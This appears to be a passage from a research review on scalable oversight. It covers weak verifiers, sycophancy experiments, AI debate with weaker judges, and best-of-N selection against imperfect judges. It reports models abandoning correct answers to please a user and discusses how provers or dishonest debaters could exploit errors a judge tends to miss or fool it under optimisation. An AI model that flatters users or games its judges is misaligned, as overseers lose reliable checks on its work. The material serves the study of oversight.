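- On problems that they solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and hardly improved at all in the other two fields.
- On problems that they solved 80% to 90% of the time, it rose steeply once a verifier could solve about 90% itself.

Filtering answers with GPT-4o instead of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B helped little on the hardest problems or when the prover was strong. But this measure of difficulty depends on the models used, and it can't show whether a problem is hard because of its length or because it needs an obscure fact or an unusual idea.

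### Larger formulas

Random formulas remove that ambiguity because the experimenter knows exactly how they differ. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 models to decide whether each formula had a solution, which is harder than checking a proposed solution. They used MiniSat to determine the correct answers.

The first test used formulas with 75 variables. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly all formulas have solutions, and close to zero at 5.0, where almost none do. Only GPT-5 and o1 did substantially better at the higher ratio.

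The next test used unsatisfiable formulas with 5 to 140 variables. The models' success at recognising that the formulas were unsatisfiable fell sharply from 25 variables onwards. Zhang and colleagues then changed one clause in each formula to make it satisfiable, and counted a pair as correct only if a model classified both versions correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" classifies half the formulas correctly but gets no pairs right, while random guessing gets 25% of pairs right on average. At 25 variables, most models not designed for extended reasoning got fewer than 20% of pairs right.

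GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, though the second figure is uncertain because only about 20% of the 50-variable runs finished before the time limit. GPT-5 did much better on formulas with two-part clauses, for which a fast general method exists, and still performed well on them at 50 variables. This suggests that it struggled with the search and not just with keeping track of 50 variables.

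### How many clues it takes to refute an answer

The size of a puzzle doesn't determine how hard it is to refute a wrong answer, because even in a huge puzzle a single clue may contradict it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the number of clues needed to refute an answer. Its logic puzzles have questions such as which pet the Dane owns. For each wrong answer, a solver found the smallest set of clues that together rule it out.

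Yang and colleagues wrote two questions for each of twelve puzzles, using the same clues for both. One clue was enough to refute the wrong answer to the first question, while refuting the wrong answer to the second took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, depending on the puzzle. Each model answered a question, and then a scripted user insisted on the wrong answer three times. The researchers counted how often the model ended up endorsing the wrong answer, leaving out conversations in which it had given that answer from the start. Two other language models, which were given the right answer, classified the replies.

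Eight models with reasoning switched off endorsed the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 clues were needed. The rate rose at different points for different models. GLM-5.2's rate rose from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude-Sonnet-5's stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7% at twelve. These turning points are approximate because each of the four higher levels had only three puzzles.

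The verifier's ability mattered here too. On questions that needed at least four clues, models gave in to the user 35.5% of the time if they could not solve the question themselves and 3.5% of the time if they reliably could. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of these models had no reliable answer to abandon when they followed a confident user.

They ran two of the models again with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6-Luna then solved 98.1% of the harder questions, up from 24.4%, and Claude-Sonnet-5 solved all of them, up from 69.9%. The number of clues at which a model starts to fail therefore depends on how much reasoning it is allowed to do. Neither model endorsed a wrong answer in any of the 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. The analysis leaves out Claude-Sonnet-5's replies on 14 problems, mostly the largest ones, where it exceeded its limit of 64,000 tokens.

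This experiment tests resistance to pressure as well as checking. The user never insisted on a right answer, so the experiment can't measure false rejections, and a model that refused every suggestion would have got a perfect score.

### Errors marked by experts

Clues and clauses are much simpler than most work that needs oversight. For more realistic tasks, experimenters need people to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators judged every step of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and three models checked solutions they had written themselves. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the comparison shows only that the models did better than blind approval.

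A verifier may also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected five datasets of solutions that experts had either confirmed as correct or marked with their errors. They tested whether eight models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, could recognise a flawed solution and whether they could name its error. A language model judged whether the named error matched the expert's. The table compares the best model on each measure with human experts. Recognition is scored by F1, with correct solutions as the positive class.

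| Material | Recognition, best model | Recognition, experts | Error named, best model | Error named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| The constructed language Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.970 | 0.890 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Such arguments with a right verdict but wrong reasons | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |

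The figures for medical exam questions come from a single clinician, so they are a weak benchmark for human experts. On graduate-level science questions, the best model had an F1 score of 0.799. Half of the solutions it checked were flawed, so accepting all of them would have scored 0.667. F1 also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes were false acceptances or false rejections.

Recognising a flawed solution and naming its error were partly separate skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the errors. Models and experts both did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. A debate judge may often face such arguments, since a debater can defend a true answer with a bad argument.

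### Rejecting wrong proofs without losing right ones

The two kinds of mistake can have very different consequences. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that produces many proofs, few of them correct, for experts who have little time. A false rejection may lose a discovery, while a false acceptance wastes an expert's time. One-sided verification therefore means rejecting as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit, such as 5% of the correct proofs.

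Let p be the share of proofs that are right, T the share of wrong proofs the verifier rejects, and F the share of right proofs it rejects. For each right proof that passes, the experts read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

proofs. If p and F are both 5%, raising T from 35.9% to 58.0% reduces this number from 13.8 to 9.4.

Those two values of T come from Nie and colleagues' results on research-level proofs. The lower value is for a baseline in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the verifier rejects the proof if enough votes are negative. The higher value is for their own system, OSVerify, which divides the proof in two, divides each part again, and has a model look for possible errors in the whole proof and in every part. The model then judges 16 times whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if any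 suspected error gets enough votes. This works better because judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. For the same reason, a debate judge benefits from an opponent who names the disputed step.

The table gives the share of incorrect proofs that the verifier rejects when it may reject at most 5% of correct ones. Nie and colleagues also trained one of the models to judge suspected errors.

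| Proofs | Model | Votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam competition | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5-mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| Research problems (FirstProof) | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
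| Research problems (FirstProof) | GPT-5-mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

Training made the greatest difference when the verifier had to accept every correct proof. Under that condition, gpt-oss-120b rejected none of the wrong Putnam proofs before training and 85.8% afterwards. But the correct Putnam proofs were official solutions, while models had written the wrong ones, so the verifier might have learned to tell them apart partly by style. On the research problems, which did not appear in training, the rejection rate for wrong proofs rose only from 50.4% to 57.8%.

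Nie and colleagues also used the same proofs to choose the number of votes needed for rejection and to report their results. On new proofs, a threshold chosen in advance might reject more than 5% of the correct ones. Even the trained verifier accepted 38% of the incorrect research-level proofs.

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and it found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed these mistakes, but nobody knows how many others OSVerify missed. The papers' main conclusions held after corrections.

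### Honest mistakes and chosen ones

Most of the wrong answers in these experiments came from models that were attempting to answer correctly. Experts or models wrote some of the others on purpose, but none of the provers learned which errors a particular verifier tends to miss. Yang and colleagues' scripted user pushed wrong answers but never adapted its arguments to the model. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of deceptive models.

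The formula with 213 clauses shows how large the difference can be. A random assignment violates about 27 clauses on average. Suppose a verifier independently overlooks each violated clause with 20% probability. It will almost never accept such an assignment, so a test with random wrong answers would find practically no false acceptances. But a formula of this size has on average about 15,000 assignments that violate exactly one clause. If a prover finds and submits one of these, the verifier accepts it 20% of the time. A prover that also knew which clauses the verifier tends to overlook could get wrong answers accepted more often.

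Experimenters could measure this with the same generator by reporting false acceptances separately for assignments that violate one clause, two clauses and so on. Written proofs have no such scale, and finding the errors a verifier is most likely to miss requires a prover that searches for them.

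## Weak language models judging stronger ones

A verifier that misses an error may still recognise it once it is pointed out. Researchers test how often this happens by having strong language models argue before a weaker judge and measuring whether the arguments improve its verdicts. They make the judge weaker either by hiding a text from it or by using a smaller or older model.

### Hidden passages and visible problems

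The early studies let debaters read a text that was hidden from the judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran such debates about short stories. Debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, with either people or weaker models as judges. This time debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

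Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that see everything the debaters see. Their 2024 study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article the questions were about. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, judges and debaters had the same information. The last task combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models, including Gemini Pro 1.5, served as judges.

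Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but that is an easy baseline. Comparing debate with the judge answering the question alone is a harder test.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
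| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate. On the tasks with an article, every judge did better reading the article than following a debate about it. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and asking the judge to reason before its verdict had no effect or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions.

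Debate looked better when the strong model could choose its own side. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the strong model chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who heard from a single consultant believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more wrong answers, but also a few more right ones.

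### A critic that may agree

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the problem and a complete answer. One model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it is right, and argues for that view. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, the same procedure without the critic.

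The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, which come with test cases, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic took part.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
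|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| ARC | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The 14.0-point gain on code also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, falling to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt that made the consultancy judge more accurate.

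In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later speeches changed at most 6% of the verdicts and made no measurable difference to macro-F1.

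### The gap between critic and judge

The size of the debater's lead over its judge in solving problems does not explain which pairings benefited from debate. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its own, but debate helped Qwen3.5-122B's judge and not gpt-oss-120B's.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. In the two pairings that gained nothing from debate, this gap was close to zero, at slightly below zero for the gpt-oss models and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair. In the other three, the critic was clearly better, and seeing its argument brought the judge within three points of the critic's macro-F1.

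The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's argument instead of taking it on trust. If a critic writes that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with an empty list, or it can just note the disagreement and decide whom to believe. The researchers looked for signs of checking in transcripts where the verdict was right. The judges in the three successful pairings checked in at least 88% of these cases, with or without debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

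Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. Figures the researchers later gave in a public discussion also cast doubt on the condition about checking. On code, Qwen3.5-35B labelled 87.5% of solutions correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The figures for gpt-oss-20B were 90.3% and 56.4%. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of both drops. But the judge that seemed to check almost everything did no better against a wrong critic than the judge that seldom checked. The researchers suggested that the judges were probably rubber-stamping much of the time, despite instructions to verify.

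### The dispute over F1

In the same discussion, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it favours a judge that uses both labels about equally, even if the judge is guessing. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so it could get a lower score without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong solutions. One judge flips a coin for each, and another approves 90% of them at random.

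| | Coin-flipping judge | Judge that approves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The second judge's F1 for "incorrect" is low because it applies that label to only 20 solutions, 10 of which are wrong. Neither judge can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, yet their macro-F1 scores differ by almost ten points.

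The researchers accepted the point and calculated how much of their result it could explain. For the larger Qwen pair on code, 73.7% of the solutions were right, and the judge approved 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. A judge that approved solutions at random at those rates would have a macro-F1 score of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. The bias therefore accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference.

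They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions approved minus the share of wrong solutions approved. Both guessing judges in the example have a J of zero. Debate still had a significant advantage in the three successful pairings, so the objection to macro-F1 is correct but doesn't overturn these results. Balanced accuracy, which carries the same information as J, rose by 13.1 to 14.3 points in these pairings and by about one point or less in the other two. Plain accuracy rose less, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, partly because a judge that approves too much loses little accuracy when most solutions are right.

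### Debate without an adversary

More seriously, the same critic objected that a second debater that may choose its own side is closer to an extra grader than an adversary, because it reviews an answer and reports its honest opinion. The researchers agreed that their format was collaborative. They had chosen it because consultancy also lets the proposer choose its answer, and a fair comparison shouldn't force the second debater to lie.

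The plan is to train models in both collaborative and adversarial versions. In the collaborative version, the two models would compete for a reward when they disagree. When they agree, they would get nothing if their answer is right and both lose if it is wrong. The judge would then have to notice errors that neither model had pointed out, which is the task it needed help with.

The mathematics problems that the researchers added in June 2026 show why the baseline matters. For the gpt-oss models, debate now beat consultancy, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 against 0.682. But the judge's baseline score, when it saw only the problem and the proposer's answer, was 0.750. The consultant's speeches had misled the judge, and adding a critic only brought the score back to about the baseline. On code, however, the larger Qwen pair's judge scored 0.661 with the answer alone and 0.833 with a debate, so the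 critic did help there.

### People and models as judges

Most of these studies use small models as substitutes for people, which is cheap but assumes that the two respond to arguments similarly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested both on the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each debater took three turns of up to 100 words each.

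The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. About half began with a true general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners once existed, and half with a false one. The table compares the people in the basic debate experiment with several models. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect.

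| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

People who questioned a single consultant did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the gain from debate is less secure than its p-value suggests. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterward. Because this group started below the 50% expected from guessing, its accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only led people to guess again. Its final accuracy is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The evidence is stronger when this group is combined with people who read a debate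 before a group discussion. Across everyone combined, 61.3% chose the true statement after the debate.

Taking a vote among several people worked better than asking one. With votes weighted by confidence, groups went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no improvement beyond that from reading it.

Most of the models already knew the answers, which makes them hard to compare with the people. The researchers tried to correct for this by instructing each model to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed overall, and it fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when instructed to hold the false belief. However, the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to give it up if the arguments were strong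 enough, so a model that keeps the false belief may just be following the first instruction.

A small model can therefore make a protocol look either worse or better than it would be for people. Gemma-3-4B lost almost 25 points by reading debates that seem to have helped people, so an experimenter who tested only that model would conclude that debate is harmful. A model that already knows the facts can make a protocol look safe for people who don't. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and enlarging the panel from three to seven did not make it more accurate. Panels of people may be less prone to these problems than panels of models.

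### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

The people in the debate experiment did not know which side the AI system favoured. In practice, a reviewer will often see the system's answer first and know that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people under these conditions with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and set its accuracy at 75%, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

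In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. They answered 71% correctly, slightly but significantly below what they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, a one-turn debate. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found the same advantage with models as judges.

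In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They may have confirmed some true detail in the answer and taken it as support for the conclusion, as the judges of the fictional continents did with their lookups. Ten people who worked without any AI also scored 73%, but the group was so small that this is only a rough comparison.

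Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people with an assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants were right less often when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and copying the assistant if you don't.

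A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the entire gain. With four options, a person who scores 57.2% alone might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If, instead of guessing, that person copied an assistant that was right on 65.6% of those questions, they would score about 80%, which is above the 75.4% that participants reached. The strategy works without the person detecting any errors in the assistant's reasoning, and it stops helping once the assistant correctly answers every question the person knows.

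### Resolving disagreements together

If weak judges struggle to decide who won an argument, the strong models could try to resolve the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this as an alternative to debate. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have had five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

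The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the same pairs of models debated with fixed positions, or wrote arguments without seeing each other's.

| Who gives the final answer, and how | GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
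| Judge, without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge, after separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges who heard the models debate did no better here than picking one of the two models' answers at random, which would be right half the time. Disagreement resolution, in which the models argue separately, beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models, and clearly so in eight.

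But it is doubtful that the judge was overseeing anything. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how well the strong models correct each other. The setup is close to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' OpenTrust protocol, in which the judge accepts whatever it is told. On average, the judge would have done slightly better by always accepting the better model's answer, though that would require identifying the better model. Only one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did better together than its better member did alone.

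Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the right answer, and say that debate is equally vulnerable to a dishonest model. This underrates debate, because a dishonest debater faces an opponent that gains by exposing it. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to persuade the other model to change its answer, and the judge will almost certainly accept the result. Even without dishonesty, the models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which left the judge with no objection to consider.

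A judge has to understand an argument before it can benefit from seeing both sides. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but around three points worse for stronger ones, including GPT-4.

### What a smaller judge changes

A smaller model usually knows less and reasons less reliably, and it may be easier to persuade. Using it as the judge changes all three at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* ranks its debater and judges by their results on public benchmarks, which measure a broad mix of abilities. Elo ratings from games between models are another way to measure the capability gap, but they also combine several skills in one number.

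Gullibility is the easiest of the three to mistake for skill. For example, two hypothetical judges could each be right 65% of the time alone, while one always adopts the critic's view and the other ignores it.

| | Critic right 85% of the time | Critic right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that always follows the critic | 85% | 40% |
| Judge that ignores the critic | 65% | 65% |

With a good and honest critic, the gullible judge appears to benefit greatly from debate. It would also meet Elasky and colleagues' condition about the critic–judge gap, and its score would match the critic's. Their successful judges' scores nearly matched their critics' too. Researchers can tell the gullible judge from a discerning one only if the critic is often wrong, or wrong on purpose. Training models to win debates could produce such critics.

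Experimenters can separate the judge's knowledge, reasoning and gullibility by changing one at a time. To vary knowledge, they can use the same model for the judge and the debaters but hide some of the facts from the judge, as in the experiment with fictional continents and limited lookups. To vary reasoning, they can keep the same model and limit how long it can reason before giving a verdict. To measure gullibility, they can choose problems that the judge reliably solves alone, present a false objection, and count how often the judge changes its verdict.

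In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the same company made the debater and the judge, which also needs a control. Models from the same company may overlook the same errors, or they may understand each other's arguments unusually well. Pairing each judge with debaters from several companies would show which effect is larger, and the researchers say they intend to run this test.

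## What happens when answers are optimised against a weak judge

A developer who can't check answers directly can sample many from the system and keep one that a weak verifier accepts. Suppose 10% of the system's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1% are right to begin with, the verifier accepts nine right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so 15% of the accepted answers are right.

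### A ceiling that more samples don't raise

This verifier is 18 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 11. Drawing more answers doesn't change these results. At starting odds of 1 to 9, the verifier accepts an answer 13.5% of the time with one draw and almost always with 50, but the first answer it accepts has a 67% chance of being right in both cases.

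Only a better verifier or a better prover raises this ceiling. If 1% of answers are right and the developer wants 95% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier can accept at most about one in every 2,090 wrong answers. A second check with independent errors would multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by another factor of 18, but a second check that repeats the first one's mistakes would add nothing.

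When questions vary in difficulty, drawing more samples can even lower the accuracy of accepted answers. Suppose the system is right 19% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the other half. With one sample per question, most accepted answers come from the easier half, and 67% of all accepted answers are right. If the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer to every question, accuracy is 81% on the easier half and 15% on the harder half, or 48% overall. When the verifier rejects every answer to a hard question, this at least shows that the system has no acceptable answer, but that signal is lost if the system samples until one is accepted.

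### Choosing the highest score

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case in which the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average gain in quality from selecting with the judge is then exactly ρ times the gain from selecting with perfect scores. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the gain at every N, so it needs about 32 answers to match a perfect judge choosing among four.

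In this model, a weak judge makes extra samples less useful but never harmful. With real judges, extra samples can be harmful because a judge's largest errors may be on the answers it scores highest. In the image game, for example, the strongest consultants found rare cells on which the judge was confidently wrong.

To measure this, Reddy M and Karmakar used small programs. Each hidden target program has four steps, drawn from six operations such as "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate program's true quality is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the target's. The judge is a linear formula that scores a candidate without running it, based on its length and which operations and pairs of operations it contains. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each of 60 tasks, on 1,000 random programs whose true quality they had computed.

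Their measure, soundness under pressure, divides the average quality of the program the judge picks by the average quality of the best program in the same sample. This differs from the soundness of a proof system.

| Programs drawn | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The first value doesn't measure the judge's ability, because with a single program there is nothing to choose between. The later decline combines two effects. Up to roughly 512 programs, the judge's picks improved, but the best available program improved much faster. After that, the picks got worse. At 2,048 programs, the judge's choice matched 10.4% of the test outputs on average, compared with 83.1% for the best program and 7.9% for a program drawn at random. Even these final picks were slightly better than random ones, although the paper says that pressure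 "inverts" a judge of this kind.

In a larger version of the test, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, the quality of the judges' picks no longer declined outright. As the sample grew to 4,096 programs, a shallow judge's soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32, but the quality of its picks levelled off at around 0.18. A stronger learned judge's soundness fell to 0.59, and its picks were still improving at the largest sample size.

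The same team also tested language models as judges of Python code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 programs for each problem, and either Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them without running them. On one set of 60 problems, as the number of samples rose from two to 32, the weaker judge's soundness fell from 0.84 to 0.73. The stronger judge's fell from 0.86 to 0.82, though that drop could be due to chance. The team left out about half the original problems because every sample was equally good, so the set had few hard problems, where a judge is most likely to fail.

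The model that wrote these programs had not been trained to fool a judge. When the experimenters asked it to write subtly wrong code, most of its code was correct. But on 13% of the usable problems, the ordinary samples included a program that the weaker judge scored at 0.8 or more and that passed at most a fifth of the tests. The experimenters used the test results to find these programs, so the 13% measures how often such a program was available, not how often the judge would have chosen it.

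### Selecting whole debates

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-N in 2026 to test whether a critic protects a weak judge. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge reads every branch and scores it by the probability it gives to "yes" (the solution is correct) relative to "no". Each question takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model and costs around $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

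Once the tree exists, the experimenters can set the pressure on each player without generating anything new. They first work out how each solution scores when the critic picks the most damaging of m critiques, and then have the proposer pick the best of n solutions by those scores. With a pool of 50, a solution of rank r, counted from the worst, gets chosen with probability

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

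The top-ranked solution therefore has a 2% chance when n is 1, an 18% chance when n is 10, and a 33% chance when n is 20.

The main test used 28 questions, made up of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. The experimenters chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, so that selection could raise or lower accuracy. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, and further runs used other debaters and judges. The measure was answer accuracy.

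- On LiveCodeBench, selecting against the judge alone raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.
- On ARC-AGI-1, selecting against the judge alone already raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a rebuttal helped as well.
- On the Lean proofs, a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy again.

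The extra turns also give the strong model more text to work on the problem in. When the experimenters let the proposer use that text to think before answering, debate still did better on the programming problems and ARC puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference on average. This doesn't mean that a single critique is enough, because the unoptimised condition already averages each solution's score over all 50 critiques, which removes much of the noise from the judge's verdict. A follow-up analysis found that averaging had a large effect and that picking the strongest critique had almost none, except in the programming debates with rebuttals. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from selection, especially because the strongest few of 50 critiques give a noisy estimate.

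Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually when the critic could find an input that makes the program fail. In one published example, the task is to find how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed formula gives 6 for a centre with two single-point arms. The winning critique puts the answer at 4, and the judge's belief in the solution drops to zero. The solution is wrong, but the right answer is 5. The first step reaches one arm, and each later attempt takes two steps and finds the other arm half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge accepted a true conclusion based on a false calculation, and evidently didn't redo the two-term sum.

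### Where selection and training differ

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and chooses among N answers sampled from it. This makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, a limit similar to a quantilizer's. If a trick for fooling the judge appears in one answer in a million, best-of-20 selects such an answer at most 20 times in a million.

Reinforcement learning changes the model after each batch, so increases in the trick's frequency compound. If training comes across the trick and doubles its odds at every step, 20 steps take it from one in a million to about half of all answers. What the model learns on one question also carries over to others, so a phrase that wins approval on every question can spread to every answer. Arcadia Alignment point out that their best-of-N method can't detect this, but argue that it is still a useful first test, because selecting among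 ten answers was enough to raise approval by more than 20 points and, in some cases, to lower accuracy.

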